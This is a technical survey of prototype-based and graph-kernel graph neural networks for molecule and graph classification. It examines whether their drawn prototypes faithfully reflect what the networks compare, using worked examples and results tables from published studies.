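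The other experiment used JPEG compression, which leaves flaws that people barely see. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed all the photographs of those species. They trained networks on this mixture, then tested them on compressed photographs and on the uncompressed originals. Similarity scores were much lower for the originals, the prototypes that had matched the compressed versions best were often no longer the best matches, and accuracy was lower.

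| Encoder | Accuracy with the 100 species compressed | Accuracy with all photographs uncompressed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species are the same in both test sets, so the whole drop comes from the compressed species. If all species have about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on the compressed half fell by more than 60 points. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression, but their explanations showed only matching parts of birds, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect it.

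When Hoffmann and colleagues instead compressed random training photographs of every species, accuracy was nearly the same on both test sets (between 74% and 78%), and the scores became much more stable. They present their results as a call for caution rather than a case against prototypes, and they acknowledge that neural networks are well known to be vulnerable to both kinds of noise.

The noise experiment does not carry over directly to molecules, because a pixel can change by an invisible amount, while a chemist would notice a carbon atom replaced by nitrogen. The compression experiment has a closer counterpart. If a data set listed hydrogen atoms only for the compounds of one class, a network could learn to recognise that class by whether hydrogens were listed, even though its drawings showed ordinary pieces of molecules.

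Proszewska and Siddharth tested how stable ProtGNN's explanations are when node features or edges change at random without changing the predicted class. The explanations were less stable than those of graph kernel networks. But they suspect the random selection of subgraphs is responsible, so the result does not show that ProtGNN's encoder confuses dissimilar structures.

### One vector for several structures

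Very different graphs can have close embeddings, even without deliberately added noise. The triangular prism and K3,3 have the same embedding, so a prototype at that point represents both. If both graphs occur in the training data, they are equally near the prototype, and projection picks one arbitrarily, for example by the order in which the search finds them.

The readout can add collisions. If it sums the node vectors, the prism and K3,3 get the same embedding partly because both have six nodes. If it averages them, the number of nodes no longer matters, so the prism also gets the same embedding as four nodes that are all joined to one another, a graph with four triangles. Similarly, a ring of five carbons and a ring of six get the same embedding if the node features record only the element.

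PIGNN does not pool its node vectors before comparing them with prototypes, but it can still give nodes in different structures the same embedding. For example, without their hydrogens, cyclohexane is a ring of six carbons and nonane is a chain of nine. Every carbon in cyclohexane has two carbon neighbours, as does every carbon in nonane except the two at the ends, which are four steps from the middle. PIGNN uses three rounds of message passing, so no information about the ends reaches nonane's middle carbon, and it gets the same embedding as any carbon in cyclohexane.

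Suppose projection sets a prototype to the embedding of a cyclohexane carbon. The drawing shows everything within three steps of that carbon, which is the complete ring. Nonane has no ring, but its middle carbon is at distance zero from the prototype and gets the highest possible score. The drawing therefore shows a closed ring even though the prototype vector doesn't encode whether the carbons form one.

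A node feature that records whether an atom belongs to a ring would separate cyclohexane from nonane before the first round. But *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* points out that a two-dimensional molecular graph discards stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space. Two compounds that differ only in that arrangement have the same graph, so no encoder can tell them apart from that graph alone.

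These exact collisions follow from the architecture or the data, but training can also produce approximate ones. The encoder can reduce ProtGNN's cluster loss by placing mutagenic compounds with nitro groups and those with several fused rings near the same point. Projection then shows a fragment from only one kind of compound, although both kinds match the prototype.

A prototype can also end up between two groups that the encoder separates. The cluster loss adds up squared distances, and the mean of a set of embeddings minimises that sum. Suppose half the graphs nearest to a prototype have embeddings at 0 on some axis and the other half at 2. The average squared distance is 2 if the prototype is at 0, but 1 if it is at 1. The cluster loss alone therefore favours the midpoint, where there may be no graph. *Mochi* (2026) describes a similar problem for prototypes that are class averages: if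 a class contains both well-connected and peripheral nodes, its average can lie between the two groups and represent neither. More prototypes per class would help if each group had its own.

### Trained on whole molecules, drawn as fragments

The basic ProtGNN compares its prototypes with whole graphs, so a prototype can encode anything that distinguishes typical molecules of its class, including their size and the structures around a functional group. Projection then has to represent all of these features with a fragment.

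A simplified example with nitrobenzene shows how the match can fail. Suppose the encoder only adds up the element vectors of the atoms. Ignoring hydrogen, nitrobenzene has six carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens, so its embedding is (6,1,2). Suppose also that a prototype lies exactly at that point and the search has found two candidate fragments.

| Fragment | Embedding | Squared distance from (6,1,2) |
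|---|---|---|
| The carbon ring | (6,0,0) | 5 |
| The nitro group and two carbons | (2,1,2) | 16 |

Projection picks the ring because six carbons account for most of the embedding. But the prototype also encodes the nitrogen and both oxygens, and replacing any of them would have changed its score. If the encoder averages the vectors instead of adding them, the squared distances become about 0.17 for the ring and 0.11 for the nitro fragment, so projection picks the nitro fragment. The fragment a chemist sees therefore depends on whether the encoder adds or averages, a technical choice unrelated to chemistry.

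Real encoders are more complicated, but ProtGNN prototypes drawn by other researchers fit this pattern. *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* criticizes whole-graph comparison and supports the criticism with drawings in which the prototypes for mutagenic compounds contain many rings but leave out the nitro group.

In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) retrained ProtGNN and drew the prototypes with the largest weights. For mutagenic compounds in MUTAG, the top prototype had no nitro group. For BA-2motifs, they drew the top four prototypes of each class. No prototype for graphs with a five-node ring captured the ring. One prototype for graphs with a house contained the house, but with other nodes attached.

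Both works introduce networks that compete with ProtGNN, and each presents only a few drawings, so we can't tell from them how often ProtGNN's drawings fail. The drawings also don't show what causes a failure. In the simplified example, the nitro group is missing from the drawing although the original prototype contained it. Finding out whether a trained ProtGNN responds to nitro groups would require changing the group in some test molecules and seeing whether the scores change.

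### Projection and the training that follows it

ProtGNN gives each prototype the embedding of whatever fragment its short tree search returns, so the drawing matches the vector even if the search misses the nearest fragment. But a poor match moves the prototype further from its trained position, which changes its scores for every input.

A more serious difficulty is that an encoder trained on whole molecules has to embed fragments cut out of them, and cutting changes the surroundings of the remaining atoms. In nitrobenzene, the carbon that holds the nitro group has one nitrogen and two carbons as neighbours. In the five-atom fragment above, it has the nitrogen and only one carbon, and the other carbon in the fragment has one neighbour instead of two. If few training molecules contain carbons with such surroundings, training has not determined where the encoder should place the fragment.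 Its embedding may then lie close to the prototype for reasons that have little to do with the nitro group.

Proszewska and Siddharth raise this problem for tests that feed cut-out explanations back into a model, but projection also feeds cut-out subgraphs into the model. The problem should affect ProtGNN+ less, because its encoder also processes selected subgraphs during training. PIGNN avoids it in projection by using embeddings of nodes that are still in their original graphs.

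Even a perfect projection matches the network only until training resumes. Zhang and colleagues train ProtGNN for up to 500 epochs, stopping early if it no longer improves, and don't mention freezing the prototypes or the encoder between projections. Without freezing, a run that stops at epoch 145 has had about 45 epochs to move away from the drawings made around epoch 100. A run that stops before the first projection never projects its prototypes. Liu and colleagues evidently saw this risk, because they started projection at epoch 50 to guarantee that it happened at least once on every data set.

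Anyone who has the trained network can measure the mismatch by comparing each drawn fragment with its prototype. If the two have drifted apart to a squared distance of 0.1, for example, the score falls from 9.2 to 2.4, and other fragments may be closer to the prototype than the drawn one.

Projecting the prototypes after the last update to the encoder, and then training only the final layer, avoids the drift because neither the prototypes nor the embeddings can move after the projection. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their ProtoPNets this way, following the original procedure. Each training epoch of PIGNN also ends this way, so its drawings match its vectors as long as training stops at the end of an epoch.

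### Several prototypes for one pattern

If a class has more prototypes than distinct patterns, some of them may well converge, as PIGNN's did on Tree-Grid. Zhang and colleagues found that ProtGNN learned nearly identical prototypes when trained without its diversity loss.

The diversity loss reduces this problem, but projection can still match two prototypes to the same fragment, or to two fragments that differ by a single atom. This is because the loss acts on the directions of the vectors, while projection finds the nearest fragment for each prototype separately.

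Each of these duplicate drawings may be faithful, but together they mislead a reader about the number of reasons behind a prediction. If two copies of a prototype each add 2.4 to the logit of class A, the table of scores appears to contain two pieces of evidence for A, when the network has detected only one pattern and counted it twice. Duplicates also complicate tests that remove a prototype, because the remaining copy may preserve the prediction.

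Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on MUTAG. They ranked ProtGNN's prototypes by how differently each one counts towards the two classes. Then they compared how much the predicted probability of the true class dropped when they masked the top-ranked prototypes with how much it dropped when they masked all the others. With half the prototypes in each group, the two drops differed by only 0.5 percentage points on average over five runs. When the top group contained a quarter of the prototypes, masking it reduced the probability by 3.6 points less than masking the other three quarters did.

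The prototypes that should have mattered most were therefore hardly more important than the rest. Duplicate prototypes in both groups would produce this result, but so would a network whose predictions barely depend on any single prototype. Small differences may also be due to chance, since each run had only about 19 test molecules. Proszewska and Siddharth later took measurements that included a direct test for redundancy, and they also found substantial overlap between learned concepts.

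### An accurate drawing of a coincidence

Even if a network has none of these problems and every drawing shows exactly what its prototype responds to, the drawing may still be meaningless, because training rewards any pattern that separates the classes in the training data. With the compressed photographs, for example, a faithful explanation would have shown compression flaws and nothing about birds. It would still have been useful, because it would have revealed that the networks were relying on the wrong thing.

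In a small data set, some fragments are likely to occur in only one class by chance. If a fragment has no influence on the label and occurs in eight molecules, and both classes are equally common, the probability that all eight molecules belong to the same class is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. Among 400 such fragments, about three on average would occur in only one class. A prototype could learn any of these, and its drawing would correctly show a fragment that has no influence on the label.

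Researchers also disagree about which patterns are meaningful. Zhang and colleagues count carbon rings as evidence that a compound is mutagenic, in line with the usual ground truth for MUTAG. *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* calls ring structures uninformative because they are common throughout the molecules. A prototype drawn as fused rings would therefore count as meaningful only by the first standard.

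Counting the rings and nitro groups in each class could resolve the part of this disagreement that is about the data. The number of rings can't help a classifier if rings are equally common and equally numerous in both classes, but a network can reasonably use it if mutagenic compounds tend to have more. Similarly, if most of the harmless compounds also had a nitro group, a good classifier would have to rely on something else, and a prototype without a nitro group would not be a mistake.

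Chemists would have to judge the rest, but none of these comparisons showed them the drawings. Researchers who design such networks judged the prototypes, usually by looking for a motif they expected. Proszewska and Siddharth likewise describe existing assessments as mostly visual inspection. A study with chemists could establish whether fused rings are a plausible cause of mutations, but testing whether ProtGNN's scores depend on the rings requires changing the rings in test molecules and running the network again.

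## Do newer designs give better prototypes?

Each newer design corrects only some of the faults in ProtGNN's prototypes. PxGNN ensures that the drawing of a prototype matches what the network compares, PGIB compares prototypes with a selected part of the molecule, and GraphNNK uses no learned prototypes at all. All of them still compare embeddings, so none can distinguish two structures that have the same embedding. Most of the evidence for these designs is scores and pictures from the designers themselves. When another group retrained PGIB, hiding its top-ranked prototypes hardly changed its predictions.

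### PxGNN: generating the prototype graph

ProtGNN learns a prototype as a vector and then searches for a fragment to draw. *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (Dai and Wang, 2022) introduces PxGNN, which instead generates a prototype graph first, then compares its embedding with the input's. The graph drawn is therefore the one the network uses in the comparison, and there is no projection for later training to undo.

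Each prototype consists of one learned vector $\tilde h_i$ for each of its nodes. A decoder computes the node's features from this vector, and then a link weight between 0 and 1 for every pair of nodes:

$$\tilde x_i = \text{MLP}(\tilde h_i), \qquad \tilde S_{ij} = \sigma(W \cdot [\tilde x_i, \tilde x_j]).$$

Here MLP is a small neural network, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $W$ is learned. Dai and Wang choose starting graphs by training the encoder on the labels, clustering each class's embeddings and taking the training graph nearest to each cluster's centre. They keep a link from the starting graph in the prototype if its weight exceeds 0.2, and add a new link only if its weight exceeds 0.8.

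The reconstruction loss teaches the decoder to produce graphs like those in the data. The network encodes each training graph, decodes it again and compares the result with the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\Bigl[\lVert \hat X_i - X_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{(j,k)\in E_i}\Bigl(-\log S_{jk} - \sum_{n}\log(1-S_{jn})\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first part compares the decoded features $\hat X_i$ with the true features $X_i$. The second part penalises low weights for the true links in $E_i$ and high weights between node $j$ and 50 randomly drawn nodes $n$ not linked to it.

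The classification loss compares a graph's similarity $s$ to the prototypes of its own class, $P_{y_i}$, with its similarity to all prototypes $P$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{c} = -\frac{1}{|D_L|}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\sum_{p\in P_{y_i}} e^{s(G_i,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{p\in P} e^{s(G_i,p)/\tau}}.$$

$D_L$ is the set of labelled graphs, and Dai and Wang set $\tau$ to 1. With the scores from the earlier ProtGNN example (2.40 and 0.69 for class A, 0.22 and 0.22 for class B), class A's share is 84% and the loss is 0.18. A third loss keeps the node vectors of each prototype close to those of its starting graph.

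The decoder computes a link weight only from the features of the two nodes, which is a weakness for molecules. If the decoder reproduced the elements in nitrobenzene perfectly, all six carbons would have identical features, so every pair of carbons would get the same link weight. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.8 would then keep the bonds of the starting molecule and add no others. The ring in the drawing would come from that molecule, not from anything the prototype had learned. In practice, the generated features are continuous, so the carbons may differ slightly, but a node can also be partly carbon and partly nitrogen. Dai and Wang say that users could add constraints from a field such as chemistry.

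They assess the prototypes with two scores. The confidence score is a separately trained GNN's confidence that a prototype belongs to the right class. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the data form tight, well-separated clusters around the prototypes.

| Data set | Confidence, ProtGNN | Confidence, PxGNN | Silhouette, ProtGNN | Silhouette, PxGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 55.9% | 94.5% | 0.629 | 0.745 |
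| Graph-SST2 (sentences) | 62.3% | 94.9% | 0.037 | 0.309 |
| Cora | 41.7% | 98.4% | 0.083 | 0.228 |
| PubMed | 66.7% | 99.9% | 0.239 | 0.423 |

The gaps are large, but the comparison gives PxGNN an advantage. Its prototypes start as complete training graphs, while ProtGNN's are fragments, and a GNN trained on complete graphs is likely to make less confident predictions on fragments. Dai and Wang also tuned their settings partly on prototype quality.

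A data set with known prototypes gives better evidence. Dai and Wang picked five sentence graphs per class, made 20 noisy copies of each and checked how close the learned prototypes came to the ten originals. The average distance was 2.23 for PxGNN, against 2.88 and 2.94 for prototypes made with two post-hoc explainers. The comparison did not include ProtGNN. The distances were also computed from another network's embeddings, so the test, like prototypes themselves, relies on the assumption that graphs with close embeddings are similar.

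PxGNN removes the mismatch between a prototype's drawing and its vector, but it still compares whole graphs. It can also learn duplicate prototypes, as Dai and Wang found when they used too many per class and obtained several similar ones for a single true pattern.

### PGIB: comparing only a selected part

In *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (2023), Seo, Kim and Park set out to correct the fault of comparing prototypes with the whole input graph. Their network, PGIB, selects one subgraph of the input and compares all prototypes with it. ProtGNN+ also selects subgraphs, but it makes a separate selection for each prototype.

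PGIB's training objective uses mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. With two equally common classes, the label has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether a molecule contains a fragment removes the whole bit if the fragment occurs in every molecule of one class and none of the other, but removes nothing if it occurs in every molecule of both classes.

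Let $G$ be the input graph, $S$ the selected subgraph and $Y$ the label. The graph information bottleneck, which PGIB builds on, minimises

$$-I(Y;S) + \beta I(G;S).$$

The first term rewards a subgraph that predicts the label. The second penalises it for retaining information about the input, and without this term the network could simply select the whole graph. The number $\beta$ sets the balance. Seo and colleagues bring in the prototypes $P$ by rewriting the first term:

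$$-I(Y;S,P) + I(Y;P\mid S) + \beta I(G;S).$$

**$-I(Y;S,P)$** rewards subgraphs and prototypes that together predict the label. In practice, this term becomes the usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier that uses the similarity scores.

The term $I(Y;P\mid S)$ is the information that the prototypes add about the label once the subgraph is known. It equals $I(P;Y,S) - I(S;P)$. Minimising the first part would remove information about the label and the subgraph from the prototypes, so Seo and colleagues leave it out to keep the prototypes interpretable. Minimising the remaining part, $-I(S;P)$, encourages the prototypes to share information with the selected subgraphs.

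**$\beta I(G;S)$** compresses the input. A small network gives each node a probability of being kept, and random noise replaces the embeddings of the rest.

The rewriting alone does not change the objective, because the first two terms add up to $-I(Y;S)$ whatever the prototypes are. The prototypes affect the objective only because Seo and colleagues drop part of the second term. This may be a sensible choice, but it means information bottleneck theory does not guarantee good prototypes.

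The subgraph's embeddings can also carry information about the rest of the graph, because PGIB adds the noise after message passing, when each node's embedding already reflects its surroundings. If PGIB keeps only the nitro group of nitrobenzene, the picture highlights just three atoms, but the nitrogen's embedding can still carry information about the ring. The final layer receives the subgraph's embedding directly as well as the similarity scores, so the network can base a prediction on the embedding and largely ignore the prototypes.

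PGIB merges prototypes to reduce duplicates. It starts with seven per class and regularly merges the 30% of pairs whose scores are most alike across all the training subgraphs. Each merge removes one prototype of the pair and adds its weight to the other's. If two copies had each added 2.4 to a logit, the remaining one would add about 4.8, and a reader would see one piece of evidence instead of two. PGIB still projects prototypes using tree search on cut-out fragments, as ProtGNN does.

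Seo and colleagues compared PGIB with ProtGNN on accuracy and in pictures, but did not report explanation scores for ProtGNN. Over ten runs on MUTAG, the better version of PGIB reached 85.5% accuracy (standard deviation 5.2 points), against 80.5% (9.1 points) for ProtGNN. On NCI1, a set of 4,110 compounds tested against lung cancer cells, it reached 78.3% against 74.1%. In the MUTAG pictures, PGIB highlights the nitro groups, while ProtGNN misses some of them or adds other structures.

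The explanation test compares PGIB with two post-hoc explainers and two other bottleneck networks on four properties of drug-like molecules. It keeps or removes the half of the nodes that each method ranks highest. With merging, PGIB scored best or tied for best. But keeping only its selected half lowered accuracy by 38 to 54 percentage points, so the explanations were far from sufficient, even if part of the drop comes from half a molecule being an unusual input. Removing the selected half, which measures necessity, lowered accuracy by 64 to 80 points. Without merging, PGIB trailed one of the other bottleneck networks on three of the four necessity scores.

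Seo and colleagues compare different numbers of prototypes using drawings for MUTAG, which show little variety with three prototypes per class and more with nine. They give no score for this comparison, so it's unclear whether the additional prototypes improve the explanations. They also acknowledge that a selected subgraph may not correspond to any real functional group.

### Do the prototypes affect the prediction?

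On MUTAG, masking ProtGNN's top-ranked prototypes had hardly more effect than masking the rest. Liu and colleagues ran the same test on other data sets. They also ran it on a retrained PGIB and on their own network, GraphOracle, which uses actual training subgraphs instead of learned prototypes.

GraphOracle collects the subgraphs by taking short random walks from well-connected nodes. It embeds the input and every subgraph with the same encoder and turns the distance $d$ between the input's embedding and each subgraph's into the score $e^{-d^2/2}$. Fully connected layers predict the class from these scores, and an extra loss rewards subgraphs that the network assigns clearly to one class. GraphOracle needs no projection because every comparison involves a real subgraph, but it still compares whole molecules with fragments.

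The test masks similarity scores and leaves the molecules unchanged. It measures how much the true class's probability drops without the top-ranked half of the prototypes (or subgraphs), and how much it drops with only that half. The table gives the first drop minus the second, in percentage points averaged over five runs. This difference should be clearly positive if the top-ranked half drives the prediction.

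| Data set | ProtGNN | PGIB | GraphOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.5 | −21.9 | 32.7 |
| Mutagenicity | −0.1 | −10.2 | 20.9 |
| BACE | 4.3 | 3.9 | 26.2 |
| BA-2motifs | −4.6 | −1.3 | 26.5 |

Mutagenicity is the most informative of these data sets because it is the largest, with 4,337 molecules. There, removing the top half of ProtGNN's prototypes lowered the average probability by only 0.01 points, and keeping only that half lowered it by 0.09. Either half was enough to produce nearly the same average, which again fits duplicate prototypes. (The test averages rises and falls, so some changes may also have cancelled out.)

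PGIB failed differently. On MUTAG, removing the top half of its prototypes slightly raised the probability, while keeping only that half lowered it by 21.5 points. Keeping only the top quarter lowered it by the same amount. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the subgraph embedding that PGIB passes directly to its final layer. If the test removes that embedding along with the other scores, the drop would be large however many prototypes remain. In that case, a reader who looked only at PGIB's similarity scores would miss most of the reason for its predictions.

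Competitors ran this test, and their version of PGIB performed much worse than the original. It reached 75% on MUTAG and 54% on BA-2motifs, where guessing gives 50%, so we can learn little about a well-trained PGIB from its result on BA-2motifs. Christiansen and colleagues had measured 51% for ProtGNN on BA-2motifs, but the competitors' version reached 99.6%, so ProtGNN's design doesn't make failure there inevitable.

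GraphOracle's advantage also needs some caution. Its extra loss favours a few decisive subgraphs, which also improves results on the test. The test changes only scores, so it can't show whether a drawing captures what a score depends on.

Liu and colleagues address that question with pictures. GraphOracle's top subgraph for mutagenic compounds is a nitro group, while PGIB linked the nitro group to the harmless class. However, GraphOracle ranks its subgraphs by the weights of its final layer. On most data sets, an earlier layer mixes the scores of all the subgraphs, so a final weight does not correspond to any single subgraph.

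### GELATO: matching several points and applying rules

PGIB reduces the selected part of a molecule to one vector. *Optimal Transport Prototypes and Symbolic Logic Combination for Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Vincent, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents GELATO, a network in which a prototype is a set of separate points in the embedding space. GELATO compares these points with the input using partial optimal transport.

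Optimal transport treats each point as holding some mass and finds the cheapest way to move the mass from one set of points to another. In the partial version, only a share $s$ of the mass has to move. Let $a_i$ be the mass of node $i$, $b_j$ the mass of prototype point $j$, $C_{ij}$ the cost of moving one unit between them and $T_{ij}$ the amount moved. The standard problem is

$$\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}C_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j T_{ij}\le a_i,\quad \sum_i T_{ij}\le b_j,\quad \sum_{i,j}T_{ij}=s.$$

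Suppose a prototype has three points, one for nitrogen and two for oxygen, and the embeddings are just the element vectors from the first section. Each of nitrobenzene's nine atoms holds a ninth of the mass, and each prototype point can take a third. The squared distance between two different elements is 2. If all the mass has to move, the carbons' two thirds must go to nitrogen or oxygen points, and the total of mass times squared distance is 4/3. If only one third has to move, the nitro group matches the prototype with a total of zero, and the ring no longer counts against the match, which is the main problem with comparing whole graphs.

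The matching process pairs points one by one and does not check how they are connected. Information about bonds enters only through message passing, so a ring and a long chain whose atoms have the same embeddings would match. To make a prototype readable, Vincent and colleagues link each of its points to a representative training node and its surroundings. A prototype with three points would appear as three neighbourhoods, which may not show how the pieces fit together.

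*Optimal Transport Graph Neural Networks* (2020) had already used sets of points as prototypes, but the points were free parameters, so they matched no training structure that could be drawn. GELATO addresses this by linking the points to training nodes. The 2020 model also needed an additional loss to stop training from collapsing into solutions that made little use of the transport distances.

GELATO then passes the similarity scores to a logic layer that produces readable rules. A rule might classify a compound as mutagenic if it matches one prototype and does not match another. Such rules can express patterns that a linear layer cannot. In BAMultiShapes, for example, one class contains the graphs with exactly two motifs. Adding a grid moves a graph with only a house into that class, but moves a graph with a house and a wheel out of it. A linear layer with one score per motif would need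 to give the grid a positive weight in the first case and a negative weight in the second.

Two of GELATO's designers had already worked on logic layers. In *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification using Logic*, Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025) use a logic layer to approximate the decisions of an existing GNN. *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) argues for building logic into the network itself because highlighted subgraphs often don't show how their parts contribute to a prediction.

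A rule that mentions prototypes is unclear if the prototypes are unclear. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) argues that even rules over subgraphs are too vague for chemists, who specify atom types and bonds exactly. It proposes SymGraph, a symbolic system with no neural message passing. Vincent and colleagues' abstract claims that GELATO offers competitive accuracy and interpretable explanations, but it gives no scores that can be compared with those of ProtGNN or PGIB.

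### Doing without a fixed set of prototypes

All of these prototype networks require someone to choose the number of prototypes, which *Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) calls a common drawback. The network in that paper divides each graph into soft clusters, to which a node can partly belong, and embeds the graph once for each cluster. It then predicts the class from one importance score per cluster. This removes the need to choose the number of prototypes per class, but someone still has to choose the number of clusters.

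Magister and colleagues check the resulting concepts by training a decision tree to predict the label from them. A high score shows that the concepts contain enough information for the task, but not that they mean anything to a chemist.

GraphNNK goes further and has no learned prototypes. Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026), in *GraphNNK*, train an ordinary GNN and then replace its final layer. For each new graph, they find the 50 training graphs with the nearest embeddings and give them weights $\theta$ by solving

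$$\min_{\theta\ge 0}\ 1 - 2\theta^\top k + \theta^\top K\theta.$$

The vector $k$ holds the kernel similarities between the new graph's embedding and its neighbours' embeddings, and the matrix $K$ holds the similarities among the neighbours. The model rescales the weights to add up to 1, and the probability of a class is then the total weight of the neighbours in that class.

The last term prevents neighbours that are similar to each other from counting twice. Suppose two training molecules have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the new one. If their similarity to each other is 0.95, the second gets a weight of zero because it adds nothing to the first. If their similarity to each other is only 0.6, both count, with rescaled weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. With those weights, if only the first is mutagenic, the network gives the new molecule a 62% probability of being mutagenic.

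This design has no projection, so a drawing and its vector can't diverge, and it largely eliminates duplicates. Given the embeddings, the cited molecules and their weights fully determine the prediction.

However, GraphNNK lacks a model-level explanation. It has no short list of typical cases for each class, so someone who wants to know what the model has learned would have to read many individual predictions. It also shows whole molecules without marking which part they share with the new one. The encoder can still give different graphs the same embedding, so K3,3 could still get its label from a triangular prism.

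Bolević and colleagues tested GraphNNK only on NCI1 and gave each atom just one feature, its number of neighbours, so the encoder couldn't distinguish the elements. Without hydrogens, benzene is a ring of six carbons, and pyridine is the same ring with one carbon replaced by nitrogen. The two therefore have identical embeddings, and GraphNNK could show one as a perfect match for the other.

GraphNNK's effect on accuracy depended on when training stopped. With the network saved at its best validation result, GraphNNK raised accuracy from 77.9% to 82.7% in the example Bolević and colleagues give. With the network from the end of training, it generally did worse than the ordinary final layer. They did not test the explanations, so it is unknown whether a chemist would recognise the cited molecules as relevant.

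## How does a graph kernel network classify a graph?

A graph kernel network compares its graph filters directly with the input, rather than comparing embeddings, and predicts a label from the resulting scores, called kernel responses. RWGNN compares every filter with the whole input graph. KerGNN and GKNN compare their filters with the neighbourhood of each node, and GKNN's filters remain ordinary labelled graphs throughout training.

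### Counting the walks that two graphs share

A walk is a sequence of nodes in which each node has an edge to the next. It can revisit nodes, and its length is the number of steps. The random walk kernel compares two graphs by counting pairs of walks of the same length, one from each graph.

The count uses the direct product graph. Each of its nodes is a pair of nodes, one from $G$ and one from $G'$. Two pairs are linked if their nodes from $G$ are linked in $G$ and their nodes from $G'$ are linked in $G'$, so one step in the product graph is a simultaneous step in both graphs. If $A_\times$ is the adjacency matrix of the product graph (1 for an edge, 0 otherwise), each entry of $A_\times^p$ is the number of shared walks of length $p$ between two pairs.

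To take node features into account, the kernel gives each pair a similarity, the inner product of the two nodes' feature vectors. The vector $s$ lists these similarities, and the kernel is

$$K(G,G') = \sum_{p=0}^{P} \lambda_p\, s^\top A_\times^p\, s.$$

$P$ is the maximum walk length, and the weights $\lambda_p$ set how much each length contributes. Without node features, every entry of $s$ is 1 and the kernel just counts walks.

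For example, a triangle and a three-node path, both without features, have a product graph with nine nodes. Each of the triangle's three edges combines with each of the path's two edges in two ways, so the product graph has 12 edges. It has 24 walks of length one, because a walk can cross each edge in either direction. This equals the triangle's six walks of length one multiplied by the path's four.

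| Length | Walks in the triangle | Walks in the path | Triangle with path | Triangle with itself | Path with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 36 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 72 | 144 | 36 |
| Sum | | | 105 | 189 | 61 |

The path scores 105 with the triangle but only 61 with itself. A graph with more edges has more walks, so it scores higher with every graph. Dividing $K(G,G')$ by $\sqrt{K(G,G)\,K(G',G')}$ would correct for this, but the kernel formulas of RWGNN and KerGNN omit this division. A high kernel response therefore doesn't mean the filter and the input have the same shape.

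### What the kernel can and cannot distinguish

For a graph without node features, the random walk kernel's feature list contains the number of walks of each length, such as 3, 6 and 12 walks of lengths 0, 1 and 2 for the triangle. If the node features record chemical elements, the list contains the number of walks of each length for each pair of starting and ending elements. In general, if the rows of $X$ are the node features and $A$ is the adjacency matrix, the entries for length $p$ are those of $X^\top A^p X$.

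The oxygen–nitrogen–oxygen path of a nitro group shows how elements affect the score. Its list includes two walks of length 1 from oxygen to nitrogen and two from nitrogen to oxygen. For lengths 0, 1 and 2, the path scores 5, 8 and 20 when compared with itself, and 4, 0 and 16 when compared with a path that has carbon in place of the nitrogen.

The formula gives 16 even though no walk of length two between the oxygens passes through the same element in both graphs. This is because $s$ appears only at the start and the end of the product, so the formula compares only the two ends of a walk. *KerGNNs* (Feng, You and colleagues, 2022) first defines the kernel by a recursion that multiplies in the similarity of every pair of nodes along the walk, but then computes it with the formula above, which is a different function from length two onwards. The middle atom still affects the total through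 the shorter walks, which is why the carbon version scores 0 at length one.

The kernel cannot distinguish two graphs with the same list. The triangular prism and K3,3, which message passing cannot distinguish either, both have six nodes with three neighbours each, so both have $6 \times 3^p$ walks of length $p$. If all their nodes have the same features, every filter gives both graphs the same response. Whether replacing message passing with a kernel solves the problem therefore depends on which part of the input the network compares.

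### RWGNN: filters against the whole graph

*Random Walk Graph Neural Networks* (Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis, 2020) proposes a network whose filters are trainable graphs, called "hidden graphs". A filter with $c$ nodes has one trainable weight for each of its $c(c-1)/2$ possible edges and a trainable feature vector for each node. A ReLU function replaces any negative edge weights with zero.

RWGNN classifies a graph in four steps.

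1. A small neural layer transforms the feature vector of each input node. For a molecule, this means that the network learns how similar two elements should count as being.
2. The random walk kernel compares the whole graph with every filter. RWGNN keeps a separate score for each walk length instead of adding them up, so 16 filters and the lengths 0 to 3 would give 64 scores.
3. Batch normalisation rescales the scores, using their mean and spread across a batch of graphs.
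4. A fully connected network predicts the class from them.

Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis chose this kernel because most methods of comparing graphs are not differentiable, so gradient descent could not train the filters. The random walk kernel is differentiable because its value changes smoothly with every edge weight. Suppose a filter is the path a–b–c with an additional edge of weight $t$ between a and c. At $t=0$ it is a path, and at $t=1$ it is a triangle. Its (weighted) number of walks of length one is $4+2t$, so its response to a triangle at that length is

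$$6(4+2t) = 24 + 12t.$$

If a stronger response would reduce the loss, gradient descent increases $t$. The value of $t$ can also stop at 0.4, where the filter is neither a path nor a triangle, or go beyond 1.

The same change increases the filter's response to a path from 16 to $16 + 8t$. If no features are negative, adding an edge to a filter can never lower a response, so the kernel doesn't penalize a filter for edges that the input lacks. The classifier has to compare several responses to make the distinction.

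Without node features, a filter's response at length $p$ is the number of walks of that length in the input times the number in the filter. Every filter's responses are therefore multiples of the input's walk counts, so a second filter adds no information about the input. A filter's shape matters only through the number of walks it has at each length.

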